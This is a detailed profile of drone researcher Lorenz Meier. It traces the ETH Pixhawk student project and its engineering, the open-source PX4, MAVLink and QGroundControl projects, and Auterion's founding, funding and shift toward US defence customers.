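# Lorenz Meier: From Drone Research at ETH Zurich to Chief Executive of Auterion

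## Who is Lorenz Meier, and what did he build at ETH Zurich?

Lorenz Meier is a computer scientist and the chief executive of Auterion, a company that makes software and onboard computers for drones. As a master's student at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, he started Pixhawk, a project to make a small helicopter fly itself indoors using cameras. He later founded PX4, an open-source autopilot that Intel, Qualcomm, Sony and GoPro had adopted by 2017, according to Juskalian's *Lorenz Meier, 32*. He finished his doctorate at ETH that year and co-founded Auterion.

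Pixhawk was about micro air vehicles (MAVs), which are small uncrewed aircraft, here usually four-rotor helicopters (quadrotors) weighing about 1.5 kg or less. A quadrotor is unstable and needs constant correction to stay in place. It therefore carries a flight controller, or autopilot, a small onboard computer that reads the sensors and controls the motors. The most important sensors are in the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures rotation and acceleration. The flight controller uses these measurements to calculate which way is down and keep the aircraft level. It cannot track the aircraft's position for long this way, because small errors in the measured acceleration add up, so the position has to come from another source. The operator plans and follows the flight from a ground station, a computer with a radio link to the aircraft.

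### The student project

Accounts of when Pixhawk began differ by a year. According to Auterion's company history, Meier started it in 2008, while studying for his master's degree. PIXHAWK's *Project Information*, an ETH web page from August 2010, gives 2009, as does Meier's ETH page from 2012.

PIXHAWK's web pages mostly establish that the project dates from 2008 and the team from 2009. *Team* (2008), last changed on 13 October 2008, describes a team lead who was already putting together the electronics and a mechanical prototype, but lists nobody for computer vision, electronics or control. On 30 October, a post by Angel (2008) in *PIXHAWK MAV Computer Vision* announced the aim of processing camera images in real time on the helicopter and a plan to enter competitions. A later PIXHAWK project page says the work began as a one-person scholarship project and that the team officially came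 together in January 2009. In Dronecode's *September Newsletter* (2017), Meier recalled "the small Pixhawk student team in 2008", although most of the team's positions were still vacant in 2008.

The scholarship paid for two years of master's studies and a personal research project. Meier wanted to build a drone that would avoid obstacles indoors, but soon found the job too big for one student. According to Auterion's *The Story of What Powers Today’s Drone Industry* (2022), he asked his professor, Marc Pollefeys, whether he could organise a student team. Pollefeys ran the Computer Vision and Geometry Lab, which hosted the project and paid for its hardware. Friedrich Fraundorfer, a senior researcher there, was the main academic adviser. By 2011 Meier was leading the team with Petri Tanskanen, and PIXHAWK's *Team* (2011) lists Meier as founder and system designer.

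Between 8 and 14 students took part each semester. By 2012 the total had passed 40, and Auterion later put it at 50 to 60. Meier started the project, recruited for it and designed the overall system, but many other people wrote code and soldered boards, and Auterion itself acknowledges that no one person can take credit for Pixhawk.

The competitions gave the students a deadline. Arnoud Visser of the University of Amsterdam notes that from 2007 the Micro Air Vehicle competition awarded a growing bonus for autonomy. The 2009 European edition, EMAV, ran in Delft from 14 to 17 September, according to IMAV's *EMAV 2009*. Pixhawk won the indoor autonomy event there. Auterion says this followed nine months of work, which fits a January start. In July 2010 the team came second in the indoor autonomy event for rotary-wing aircraft at IMAV, the international competition, in Braunschweig.

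Auterion also writes that the winning drone had onboard computer vision, "which hadn't been done before". That claim is too broad, because Meier's own research paper refers to earlier uncrewed aircraft of 10 to 20 kg that could carry cameras and powerful computers. If anything was new, it was onboard computer vision at a tenth of that weight.

### Why the images had to stay on board

*PIXHAWK*, a 2012 journal paper by Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues, is the fullest description of the student drone. It also surveys how other groups had coped with aircraft too small to carry a proper computer. In 2006 C. Kemp, a Cambridge doctoral student, had a quadrotor send pictures from an analogue camera to a computer on the ground, which did all the calculation. Blösch and colleagues (2010) tethered their drone to a PC with a USB cable. Many other groups put no sensing on the aircraft and tracked it from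 outside with a motion-capture system such as Vicon.

None of this helps much in a real building. SPIE's *The intelligent flying eye*, an article about the Pixhawk drone, gives the example of a search for survivors in a partly collapsed building. Reinforced concrete blocks radio, so a drone that needs a computer on the ground may lose its link inside, and a cable can snag on debris. As Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues (2011) point out in *The PIXHAWK Open-Source Computer Vision Framework for MAVs*, GPS works in open areas, but reflections between tall buildings degrade it, and indoor flight needs another method.

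The closest competitor, a drone by Achtelik and colleagues (2011), carried its own computer with an Intel Atom processor. It could work out its position from camera images 10 times a second, but this used all of the processor's capacity and left none for detecting obstacles.

The Pixhawk students chose a powerful processing board and cameras first, then designed the aircraft around them. The board held a 1.86 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo, a laptop-class processor with up to six times the performance of the Atom, by the team's own comparison. It drew up to 27 watts, against 11 for the Atom. Its weight was a bigger drawback than its power draw, because the 1.0 to 1.2 kg aircraft used about 200 watts in total, 150 to 180 of them just to hover. The drone flew for 7 to 9 minutes with 8-inch propellers and 14 to 16 minutes with 10-inch ones.

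### From the camera shutter to the motors

The drone also carried a far weaker computer, a 60 MHz flight controller with 32 kilobytes of memory. The Core 2 Duo ran ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee that a task will run at an exact moment. This is dangerous when balancing on four rotors, though tolerable when analysing images. The team therefore put all image processing on the Linux computer and all steering on the flight controller. If the Linux computer failed or the connection broke, the flight controller could still make an emergency landing without position data.

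The IMU triggered the cameras with an electrical signal 30 times a second and, at the same instant, recorded the time and the aircraft's attitude (its tilt and heading). Each picture took 16 to 19 milliseconds to reach the computer's memory over USB. The time and attitude went over a separate serial line, as a short message in the team's own MAVLink format, and took at most 2 milliseconds. They always arrived before the picture, so the software could label every image with the attitude at the moment of exposure.

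The label matters because the drone can keep turning while an image is transferred, which takes 19.5 milliseconds according to the paper's timing diagram. A drone rotating at 100 degrees per second, a fifth of what its sensor could measure, turns 100 × 0.0195 = 1.95 degrees in that time. Software that paired each arriving image with the newest IMU reading would therefore have the angle wrong by about 2 degrees. If the rotation is a tilt and the camera is looking down at the floor from a height of one metre, that error moves the calculated position by about 3.4 cm. The whole chain from shutter to motor command took about 36 milliseconds, during which the drone would turn 3.6 degrees at the same rate.

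The transfer time differed slightly from image to image, and the time for image analysis depended on what was in the picture, so a programmer couldn't correct for the delay by subtracting a constant. In a preprint of the same paper, Meier, Tanskanen and colleagues report that the vision software brought the total delay to between 24 and 35 milliseconds. Without the hardware trigger, nobody could have measured the USB part of this delay.

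Next, the Linux computer had to work out a position from the image. In the 2012 tests, it used square markers printed with binary codes and placed on the floor. The software found the corners of a marker, identified it by its code and looked up its location in a stored map. It could then calculate where the camera was from where the corners appeared in the image.

Knowing the direction of gravity let the students work out the camera's position and orientation from two known points instead of four. Position and orientation consist of six unknown numbers: three for the camera's place in the room and three angles. Each known point in the image gives two numbers, how far across and how far up it appears. Three points give enough numbers but can leave several possible answers, so the standard marker software used a fourth to pick the right one. The IMU measures which way is down, which fixes two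 of the three angles, the forward and sideways tilt. That leaves four unknowns, and two points give four numbers. The students took this two-point method from Kukelova and colleagues (2010), who had worked out the formula.

Needing fewer points also makes it faster to rule out false matches. Image software often matches a point to the wrong place on the map, and the usual remedy is to try small random sets of points until one set contains no false match. If 70% of the matches are right, a random set of four is entirely correct 24% of the time, and a set of two 49% of the time. To be 99% sure of drawing at least one entirely correct set, the software needs 17 tries with four points and 7 with two.

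The Linux computer sent the finished position to the flight controller, which had kept the attitude readings for the last few images and could match the position to the right moment. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement, then smoothed the result. It predicted each new position by adding speed times elapsed time to the old one. Because the timestamps gave the true elapsed time, the filter could skip missing or bad images for up to about half a second.

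The rest was ordinary control engineering. A quadrotor moves forward by tilting forward, so the flight controller compared the actual position with the desired one, turned the difference into a desired tilt, and adjusted the four motors to reach that tilt. According to the preprint, the controller corrected the position 50 times a second and the tilt 200 times a second.

### How well it flew

For the flight tests, the team laid markers on the floor of a room with a Vicon system, which measured the drone's true position 50 times a second to within a millimetre. The drone flew using position estimates from its own camera, and the team used the Vicon measurements only to check those estimates.

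In the first test, the drone flew a rectangular path with two crossings, using positions calculated from the markers without IMU data. The estimates followed the true path closely but had frequent large errors, because slightly misplacing a corner in the image could greatly change the calculated position. In the second test, the drone flew a similar route, again steering by the marker-only estimates, and the team used the same image points to calculate its position with both the marker-only and two-point methods. The two-point estimates were clearly smoother and more accurate, without the large jumps.

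The 2012 paper shows this in graphs and gives no average error, but the 2011 paper gives a figure for a test in which Meier and colleagues had a drone hover above a textured surface without markers. The drone used the two-point method on natural features of the image 10 to 15 times a second, and its position error was below 1 cm in most cases. That is a good result, though the test took place in a laboratory, and the surface had plenty of detail.

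Meier and colleagues report that the drone deviated significantly from its planned path even though its position was known. They attribute this partly to control settings they had not tuned. Takeoff and landing ran without position feedback.

The drone also detected obstacles, using two forward-facing cameras 5 cm apart. The closer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two images. Its distance is z = bf/d, where b is the gap between the cameras, f the focal length in pixels (645) and d the shift in pixels. A shift of 43 pixels corresponds to a distance of 0.75 m, and a shift of 8 pixels to 4 m. At 4 m, an error of half a pixel changes the calculated distance by 25 cm, and the team set the maximum range there.

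To test this, the students placed a plant, a person and some cardboard along one side of the route, closer than the safety distance of 0.75 m. The drone issued alerts as it passed them. It did not steer around them: in this test it kept to its preset waypoints, and the paper leaves the use of the alerts to a future planning program. The system was also slower than the camera. One round of obstacle processing took 85 milliseconds on average, 50 of them for updating the 3D map, which allows about 12 rounds a second against 30 images. (Elsewhere the same paper gives 20 milliseconds per frame for stereo-based obstacle avoidance, which is hard to square with its own breakdown.)

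The 2011 paper comes closer to Meier's original idea. It describes an outdoor flight without GPS in which the drone followed the wall of a building, using its stereo cameras to keep a constant distance and doing all the processing on board. The drone misestimated its own track at a 90-degree corner, but this did not disrupt the flight because it was steering by the wall and did not need a correct map.

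### From master's project to doctorate

Meier started the Pixhawk student team as a master's student, though the project is sometimes mistaken for his doctoral work. He received his master's degree in 2011 with a thesis called "Fast and Robust Localization and Mapping on Micro Air Vehicles", which TU Graz's *Supervised students* lists among those Fraundorfer advised. The mistake is easy to make because the journal paper on the team's drone reached its publisher in July 2011 and came out in February 2012, by which time he was a doctoral student in the same lab.

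Meier's 2012 ETH page, *Lorenz Meier*, describes the subject of his doctoral research as localisation and 3D reconstruction on smartphones and micro air vehicles, which means working out where a moving camera is and building a model of its surroundings. He was offering students thesis topics on the Samsung Galaxy S III phone. The page lists PX4, the software he later became known for, as something he contributed to in his spare time.

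The spare-time project gradually became part of his research. The publication list *Lorenz Meier* includes a 2013 paper on live 3D reconstruction on mobile phones and a 2015 paper on PX4 as a software framework for robots with very small computers. He was still a doctoral student under Pollefeys in January 2016, when Unmanned Systems Technology (2016) reported on Qualcomm's use of PX4 in a drone platform. His 2017 thesis was titled "Dynamic Robot Architecture for Robust Realtime Computer Vision". His conference biography on Sched describes it as a doctorate on drone software architecture, without mentioning phones. The biography also lists his awards, including an ABB prize for his master's thesis in 2011, a Qualcomm fellowship in 2012, an ETH Pioneer Fellowship in 2016 and a place on *MIT Technology Review*'s list of 35 innovators under 35 in 2017.

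## What are Pixhawk, PX4, MAVLink and QGroundControl, and how did they spread?

Four open-source projects came out of the ETH drone work, and together they connect an operator's laptop to a drone's motors. QGroundControl is the program the operator uses to plan and monitor a flight. MAVLink is the message format that the drone, its onboard parts and the ground station use to exchange data. PX4 is the flight control software. Pixhawk was originally the name of the student project and its drone, but it now refers to a flight controller board that can run PX4, and to an open standard for such boards.

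The project set out to build the board and the flight software. Meier (2016) later said it produced MAVLink and QGroundControl "by accident", to support the other two. MAVLink was nevertheless the first of the four to spread.

### Sending a waypoint

To send a drone to a point 100 metres to the north, an operator clicks on the map in QGroundControl and sets an altitude. The version that Meier and colleagues described in 2011 offered waypoints for flying through, circling, taking off and landing. It also had a 3D view with Google Earth data, though the team found the flat map more convenient for planning.

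QGroundControl first detects the drone by its heartbeat, a short message that every MAVLink device broadcasts to give its type and status. On radio links, devices typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after four or five are missed, according to MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*. QGroundControl also uses the vehicle type in the heartbeat to arrange its screen.

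To upload waypoints, QGroundControl first sends the number of waypoints. The drone then requests each one in turn, and QGroundControl sends it. At the end, the drone confirms that the upload succeeded or gives a reason for the failure. If a message gets lost, the devices send it again.

However, the drone broadcasts position and attitude reports without a specified recipient and gets no confirmation. MAVLink's *Protocol Overview* explains that it does this because a ground station, an onboard computer and a cloud service often need the same data. Leaving out the address also saves bytes. Losing a position report does little harm because another soon follows, whereas losing a waypoint could put the drone on the wrong route.

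### What a MAVLink message contains

MAVLink packs each message into a frame, a run of bytes in a fixed order. The format has two versions. The table gives the size of each field in bytes, as listed in MAVLink's *Packet Serialization*.

| Field | MAVLink 1 | MAVLink 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 1 | Shows where a message begins and which version it uses |
| Payload length | 1 | 1 | Number of data bytes that follow the header |
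| Flags | none | 2 | Optional features, such as a signature |
| Sequence number | 1 | 1 | Goes up by one each time, so a gap reveals a lost message |
| System ID | 1 | 1 | Which vehicle or ground station sent the message |
| Component ID | 1 | 1 | Which part of it, such as the autopilot or a camera |
| Message ID | 1 | 3 | What kind of message it is |
| Payload | 0–255 | 0–255 | The data |
| Checksum | 2 | 2 | Detects damaged or incompatible messages |
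| Signature | none | 13, optional | Protects against tampering |

Without payload or signature, this comes to 8 bytes in the first version and 12 in the second.

The payload contains only values, without names or units, so the programs on both sides must already be written to treat, for example, the first four bytes of a certain message as a latitude. A shared file defines every message, and a generator program uses it to write the code for packing and unpacking them.

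This saves space but creates a danger. If a developer adds a field to a message and updates only the drone, the ground station could mistake an altitude for a speed. To prevent this, the generator calculates one extra byte from the message's name and the names and types of its fields. The sender includes that byte when calculating the checksum but does not transmit it. A receiver with a different definition will nearly always arrive at a different checksum and reject the message. (Two definitions can produce the same byte by chance, about once in 256 cases.)

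MAVLink messages are small. ROS's copy of the generated code for the heartbeat message, *mavlink_msg_heartbeat.h*, lists a 4-byte field for autopilot-specific flags and five 1-byte fields for vehicle type, autopilot type, mode, status and MAVLink version. The payload is therefore 9 bytes, and the whole message is 17 bytes in MAVLink 1 and 21 in MAVLink 2.

PX4's telemetry port runs at 57,600 bits per second by default, according to PX4's *MAVLink (OSD/Telemetry)* (2017). The port adds a start bit and a stop bit to each 8-bit byte, so it carries 5,760 bytes per second. At that speed, the longer, 21-byte heartbeat takes 3.6 milliseconds to send, and the shorter one takes 3.0 milliseconds.

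The radio is slower than the port. PX4's *SiK Radio* puts the capacity of a common type of telemetry radio at roughly 2,000 bytes a second with error correction. At that rate, the longer heartbeat takes 10.5 milliseconds to send. One heartbeat a second uses little of the capacity, but position and attitude reports use much more. A message containing six 4-byte numbers, enough for a position and an attitude, is 36 bytes long, and the radio can carry about 55 of these a second. If the numbers were sent as text, with ten characters each, the message would be 72 bytes long with the same framing, and the radio could carry half as many. If PX4 sends more than the radio can carry, the radio drops the excess.

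### Why the students did not rely on ROS

The Robot Operating System (ROS) already let programs inside a robot exchange data, and many research groups used it. In their 2012 paper, Meier and colleagues explain that it suited their drone badly because it assumed an Ethernet network between a robot's parts. The student drone instead had serial lines and USB, with a radio modem for the link to the ground. A bridge program therefore had to rewrite every ROS message into a serial format, which added delay, and each type of serial device needed its own bridge. MAVLink messages could pass unchanged between a serial line, a radio and WiFi, so one general bridge was enough.

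ROS also depended on a central server process, and if that process crashed, communication between the drone's programs could be disrupted. The students' own software, MAVCONN, avoided the need for such a server and combined MAVLink with an existing communication library, LCM.

The paper's comparison table favours MAVCONN on nearly every row. But MAVCONN's designers chose the rows, and two of them, stereo triggering and IMU synchronisation, are special features of the student drone. The difference in speed was modest, with MAVCONN taking 100 to 1,100 microseconds per message and ROS taking 500 to 1,100. The students also kept a bridge to ROS so that they could use its packages, such as its interface for the Kinect depth camera. Their case against ROS was really about serial and radio links, where they had a good argument.

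### How PX4 turns a waypoint into motor commands

PX4 runs on a microcontroller, a small processor of the kind found in appliances and cars. Meier, Honegger and Pollefeys (2015) describe PX4 as a set of separate modules that run in parallel and exchange data through a broker called uORB, whereas software for such chips is often one long loop that reads the sensors, does the calculations and sets the outputs. A module publishes its results under a topic, and any other module can subscribe to that topic. The module that estimates the drone's position doesn't depend on which controller uses the estimate, so a developer can replace the controller without changing the estimator.

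PX4 runs on NuttX, a small operating system for tasks with strict timing. NuttX offers programmers the standard Unix functions (POSIX), a command shell and start-up scripts, so someone who has written software for Linux can reuse much of what they know.

Say the drone is flying to its waypoint when a gust pushes its nose up:

1. The gyroscope's driver reads the rotation and publishes it.
2. The state estimator combines this with other sensor readings and publishes the drone's attitude and position.
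3. The position controller compares the position with the waypoint and publishes the tilt needed to get there.
4. The attitude controller compares that tilt with the actual one, finds the nose too high, and calls for more thrust at the back and less at the front.
5. The output driver converts this into signals for the motor controllers.

According to Meier's slides from about 2015, Dronecode's *PX4 Flight Core*, attitude control runs more than 250 times a second, with a delay below one millisecond. Slower work, such as planning a path around obstacles, can run on a separate Linux computer, much as it did on the student drone. PX4 broadcasts a message when the drone reaches the waypoint, and the operator can follow the progress in QGroundControl.

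The modules are not completely separate. According to the slides, NuttX gives them a flat address space, so they all share the same memory. A faulty module could in principle overwrite another's data. Ordinary Linux prevents this between programs.

The 2015 paper's test case was a vertical take-off and landing (VTOL) aircraft, which rises like a helicopter and flies on wings like an aeroplane. This is a demanding test of modularity because the aircraft needs one way of steering in hover, another in forward flight, and a safe transition between them, while the sensors and much of the other software stay the same. PX4's first VTOL aircraft, in 2014, were tail-sitters, which take off standing on their tails and tip forward to fly. By early 2016 the developers had added aircraft with tilting rotors and aeroplanes with four extra lifting rotors. This range of aircraft supports the paper's argument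 that the design suits experimental aircraft, though it doesn't show that a more conventional autopilot would have failed.

Meier and colleagues also made PX4 work with ROS. A PX4 module could run either on the microcontroller or as a ROS program on Linux, so researchers could combine PX4 with ROS packages for vision. According to ROS (2016), this also made PX4 drones easy to test in the Gazebo simulator, where a crash doesn't damage any hardware.

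### From a drone called Pixhawk to a standard

The student drone's flight controller was a board named pxIMU, with a 60 MHz processor and 32 kilobytes of memory. The Pixhawk board, released in 2013, had a 168 MHz processor and 192 kilobytes, plus a separate safety processor. In his slides, Meier proposes certifying only that safety part, so that any drone containing it would comply with safety rules. The slides list a safety standard among the work still to be done.

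Meier's project brought its best-known product to market through its hardware partner, 3D Robotics, an American drone company. In 2009, the company's founders, Chris Anderson and Jordi Muñoz, had released the first version of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that was the project's main competitor. 3D Robotics continued to sponsor ArduPilot's development.

This made sense for both sides because ArduPilot needed a better board and Meier's project needed a manufacturer. The ArduPilot board in the 2012 paper's comparison had a 16 MHz processor and 8 kilobytes of memory, a tenth of the Pixhawk's speed and a twenty-fourth of its memory. The two teams also worked together on the software layer beneath the flight code, and Meier thanked the ArduPilot developers for this in 2016. A drone with a Pixhawk board may therefore be running either PX4 or ArduPilot.

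Pixhawk later became a set of published specifications for the main processor's connections, the sensors and the plugs, so that a GPS receiver from one company fits a flight controller from another. Since version 5X, the flight computer has been a small module that plugs into a larger base board. A drone maker can buy the module and design its own base board. Several manufacturers, including Holybro and CubePilot, have adopted versions of the standard.

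### Why other people adopted the software

By 2011, before PX4's first formal release, more than six outside autopilots and four ground stations supported MAVLink, including ArduPilot. Any of these ground stations could work with any of the autopilots, so each new product that used MAVLink made the format more useful to the next developer. ArduPilot still uses it, according to its *MAVLink Basics*. Companies can also use MAVLink in closed products because its generated code is under the permissive MIT licence.

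PX4 has a similar licence, BSD. Companies can sell modified versions of PX4 without publishing their changes, as long as they include the original copyright notice and licence text. ArduPilot uses the GPL, which requires companies that sell drones with modified ArduPilot software to offer buyers the modified source code. Manufacturers that want to keep their improvements secret therefore have a reason to prefer PX4.

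PX4's BSD licence let the chip maker Qualcomm adapt the software on its own first and share the code later. In mid-2015 Qualcomm offered its customers its own adaptation of PX4. It then developed a second, completely open-source version with the PX4 team.

The licence can't be the whole explanation, though, since ArduPilot has spread widely too. Ukraine used it in June 2025 to attack Russian air bases with 117 drones. The GPL doesn't limit how people use the software, and it requires them to share their code only when they pass the software on. That requirement matters much more to a company selling drones than to a hobbyist, a university or an army that modifies its own.

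The Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, created the Dronecode Foundation in 2014 to bring PX4, ArduPilot and related projects together. ArduPilot left in September 2016, but Dronecode still hosts PX4, MAVLink, QGroundControl and the Pixhawk standard. Its members have included Intel, Qualcomm and 3D Robotics, and by 2022 it had more than 33 members, according to Dronecode's *Open Source* (2022).

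Because of the foundation, Meier does not own the project he started. According to PX4's documentation, no single company owns the name or controls the development plan. Meier's influence over the project has come from founding and leading it and, since 2017, also from Auterion, a Dronecode member that sells products built on the same code. Neutral ownership does not guarantee all members an equal say, because a company can still have a lot of influence over an open project by paying people to work on it.

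Universities were among the early users. Meier's slides list ETH, the University of Zurich, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the German Aerospace Center. The only figure for current use comes from the project itself. As of April 2026, its documentation refers to "millions of vehicles deployed worldwide" in commercial, defence and research use, but doesn't explain how they were counted. An earlier edition of PX4's guide referred to "thousands" of commercial systems. Growth on that scale is possible, but the two figures may not count the same things, and users of open-source software don't have to register. It is safe to say that the software is widely used, but the figure of "millions" is an estimate by an interested party.

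### When PX4 began

Published dates for the start of PX4 range from 2008 to 2012, mostly because people mean different things by the name. In a 2016 post, Meier counts from 2008, when he began the student project. Other accounts use 2009, when the team came together. But the student drone flew with the older pxIMU board, and PX4 in today's sense came later. Dronecode's list of milestones dates PX4 to 2011, and Meier's slides likewise separate the student team of 2009 from "research since 2011". The first formal release followed in March 2012.

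Dronecode's press release *Lorenz Meier is Recognized as an Honoree of MIT Technology Review’s 2017* (2017) gives a conflicting date, 2011, for Meier's release of PX4 as open source. He may have put the code online before the formal release, or the press release may have used the year the work began.

### Is Meier the "creator" of all this?

The same press release calls Meier "the creator of the PX4 project". The word "creator" fits some of the four parts better than others.

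It fits MAVLink best. The MAVLink developer guide credits Meier with the first release, in early 2009, and adds that the format now has many contributors.

The original Pixhawk was a team effort. According to Dronecode's 2022 article, Meier sought the help of fourteen fellow students, many of them more experienced than he was. Auterion sponsored the article, which makes this account more believable, because a company has little reason to play down its own chief executive. The 2012 paper acknowledges twelve students by name, along with those of earlier semesters. One of the twelve, Dominik Honegger, later co-authored the 2015 PX4 paper.

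An older version of PX4's front page lists Meier as "Project / Founder", followed by the people responsible for individual parts. David Sidrane looked after the operating system and drivers, James Goppert and Paul Riseborough looked after state estimation, and Pavel Kirienko looked after UAVCAN, which links the autopilot to devices such as motor controllers. According to Dronecode, Roman Bapst presented the VTOL controller at a developers' meeting in 2015.

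Meier is better described as the founder of PX4. He started it, led it and helped design its architecture, but other people built much of what keeps a PX4 drone in the air. In the 2017 press release, Meier said the small student team could not have grown into a global open-source community without support from ETH, Dronecode, the contributors and the partner projects.

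## How did Auterion begin, and why is it based in the United States?

Meier and Kevin Sartori, another ETH graduate, founded Auterion in Zurich in November 2017 to build a business on PX4. *Auterion AG*, the company's entry in the Swiss start-up directory startup.ch, gives that month and lists Zurich as the headquarters. Around autumn 2020, Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to businesses, wrote that the pair had founded the company in the USA. A later Auterion press release dates the founding to 2018 and credits Meier alone. A Swiss founding is better supported, because ETH Zurich (2018) already called Auterion a Swiss start-up in September 2018 and a Zurich company called Auterion AG still exists.

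Meier brought the software and his reputation among PX4 developers. Sartori's role is less clear. He gave interviews about the products, and SolidSmack's *Open source drone software startup Auterion acquires 10M* calls him chief executive in 2018, though it misspells his name. Meier held that title by 2020, and Sartori reportedly left in 2021. Onlineinfo.ch's *Auterion AG*, an unofficial copy of Swiss register data from June 2026, lists Sartori as a former board member of the Zurich company but gives no date. It lists Meier as a former chairman, although he still runs the group as chief executive.

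### Selling free software

Because PX4 is free, even for commercial use, Auterion has to sell what the code lacks. A power company that flies drones along its lines wants to know that its version of the software has been tested, that somebody will fix security holes, and that the flight records will satisfy the aviation authority. Volunteers on an open-source project have no obligation to provide any of this. startupticker.ch's *Auterion receives 10 million in seed round* described the company's first product as a fully managed system based on PX4, for safe, secure and legally compliant flying.

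The product is now called AuterionOS. Auterion also sells Skynode, a family of onboard computers that combine a flight controller with a second computer for heavier tasks such as image analysis. A drone maker that buys one doesn't have to design those electronics itself, and Auterion can charge for hardware, which can't be downloaded. The company also offers the people who fly the drones a ground control program based on QGroundControl and an online service that stores flight logs and helps with compliance reports for a whole fleet.

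*Our Investment in Auterion*, by Mosaic Ventures, one of Auterion's first backers, calls the company "Android for Drones". Many phone makers use Android, so a programmer can write an app once and sell it to all their customers. Auterion wanted the same for drones, and in 2020 it was preparing programming tools that would let outsiders write apps for a drone called Astro.

The comparison works less well for ownership. Google controls the development of Android and makes money from it through advertising and its app store. Auterion doesn't own PX4, which the Dronecode Foundation hosts, and a competitor could start selling its own supported version at any time. Auterion has a head start because it employs the project's founder.

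The early publicity also overstated PX4's market share. According to Greater Zurich Area, 75% of the world's industrial drones flew with PX4. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s drone dilemma* cites an estimate that DJI, a Chinese manufacturer with its own closed software, holds more than 70% of the global drone market. The figures come from different years and may cover different kinds of drone, but 75% is hard to believe unless "industrial" leaves out most of what DJI sells to businesses.

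### Why civilian customers were not enough

When it launched its operating system in September 2018, Auterion (2018) listed its intended uses as surveying and mapping, inspection, search and rescue, public safety and agriculture. Greater Zurich Area mentions Amazon and DHL among the company's early customers, and startup.ch adds GE Aviation and several drone makers, including Quantum Systems and Freefly Systems. The company grew to more than 70 employees in California, Switzerland and Germany.

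Romeo Durscher spent six years at DJI, where he built up its work with emergency services, before Auterion (2021) announced him as its vice president for public safety. He stayed until 2023. Durscher later told Swissinfo that Auterion had struggled to win business from customers such as fire services. Investors wanted a much larger market than fighting forest fires in California, he said, so it was "almost a no-brainer" that the company would end up supplying the war in Ukraine.

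Durscher has become a critic of the company, and he was speaking mainly about the market he worked in. The company may have done better in inspection or delivery, but its fundraising fits his account.

### The money

In September 2018, Auterion raised $10 million in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, from Lakestar, Mosaic Ventures, Costanoa Ventures and Tectonic Ventures. According to ETH Zurich, the average seed round at the time was $6.3 million in Silicon Valley and $1.17 million in Europe. The university also said that the founders had plenty of interested investors and chose international ones that wanted to develop European technology.

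Over the next seven years, Auterion raised much less than that start suggested it would. By February 2026 it had raised just over $167 million, according to PitchBook data quoted by Lunden (2026) in *Auterion, the drone software startup, eyes raising $200M at a $1.2B+ valuation*. Excluding the seed round and the $130 million that Auterion announced in September 2025, that leaves about $27 million, or roughly $4 million a year. Swiss drone companies in general lacked money for later stages of development, according to a 2024 report by the country's drone industry association cited by Swissinfo.

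The 2025 round, a Series B, came after Auterion had moved into weapons technology. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American investor, led it, and its partner Alex Ferrara joined Auterion's board. Lunden (2025), in *Auterion Raises $130M on a Valuation ‘North of $600M’*, called it an equity round of $130 million (€110 million), but the company's own release, Auterion (2025), shows that $25 million of this was not equity. Rochefort provided that money with the backing of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, and Auterion gave up no shares for it. Investors therefore bought shares for about $105 million.

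Meier valued the company at more than $600 million but would not give the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auterion Raises $130 Million, Aims to Be Microsoft for Drones* (2025). If that value includes the new money, the $105 million bought at most 17.5% of the company.

In November 2025 Auterion confirmed that Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, had taken a stake too. The two companies were already developing a common operating system for military vehicles. Other shareholders include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies.

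In February 2026, Lunden reported that Auterion was looking to raise $200 million at a valuation above $1.2 billion. Her unnamed sources said the company had become profitable and signed contracts would double its revenue to $200 million that year. A spokesman confirmed investor interest but said the company was "not fundraising at the moment". The valuation would be about six times the expected revenue. People close to a company have reason to talk up its value before it sells shares, so the valuation is best read as what they hoped for.

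It is unconfirmed whether the round closed. A Resilience Media profile, online by May 2026, described Auterion as "on the cusp" of being a unicorn (a private start-up worth at least $1 billion), which suggests that the round had not closed when the profile was written. Auterion's list of press releases, *Covered in the leading world media outlets*, still had no newer funding announcement on 24 November 2026. This is weak evidence, because the list also omits Rheinmetall's stake.

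### The Pentagon chooses PX4

Auterion's path to the United States began in September 2020, before it made anything for weapons, when the Pentagon chose PX4 and MAVLink as the common software for Blue sUAS, its programme for small reconnaissance drones. The American government wanted an alternative to Chinese drones, above all DJI's, but no Western manufacturer was close to DJI's size. Shared software let several small manufacturers offer drones that worked with the same controllers and apps.

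The Swiss press celebrated this as a victory for Auterion. *Drohne*, Handelszeitung's page of drone headlines, includes one saying that US Army drones would use "eine Zürcher Software" (software from Zurich). The Pentagon had actually picked an open-source project, and Auterion's role was to supply a government-approved version. This was still a strong position, because an army wants tested software and someone to call when it fails.

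Meier called the decision a move "of geostrategic importance". He was still looking to Europe for money then. He told the business magazine Bilanz that Central Europe should play its part in the West's digital sovereignty, and that he hoped to bring Auterion close to unicorn status within a few years.

The company meanwhile built up an American arm for government work. Errol Farr, who had joined in January 2021, became president of Auterion Government Solutions that November. In sUAS News' *Errol Farr Appointed as President of Auterion Government Solutions* (2021), Meier describes the appointment as part of a strategy begun in 2020. The unit was already working on Blue sUAS and on a second Pentagon programme, the Soldier Robotic Controller. The Pentagon was therefore a customer well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though Auterion's main business turned to defence after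 the invasion, as Lunden reports.

### From Moorpark or from Zurich?

In May 2024 Auterion (2024) announced that it had finished moving its headquarters from Moorpark, California, to Arlington, Virginia. Arlington, across the river from Washington, is home to the Pentagon. Meier said that being closer to customers would let the company respond faster and work with them more easily. In the release, Auterion also cited the billions that the Pentagon was investing in uncrewed systems. Swissinfo reports $2.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft in the 2025 budget year alone.

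Swissinfo, however, says that the headquarters moved from Zurich, and several other sources support this. startup.ch lists Zurich as the headquarters. GovCon Wire's *Errol Farr named president of Auterion Government Solutions* describes the American unit as a subsidiary of a "Switzerland-based" company, and Swiss Economic's *Auterion AG*, published by the organisers of a prize that Auterion won in 2022, calls it "Zurich-based". Bilanz reported the change under a headline saying that Switzerland was getting too small for the company, and its summary called Auterion "nun eine US-Firma" (now a US firm). That description would be unlikely if the company had only moved from California to Virginia.

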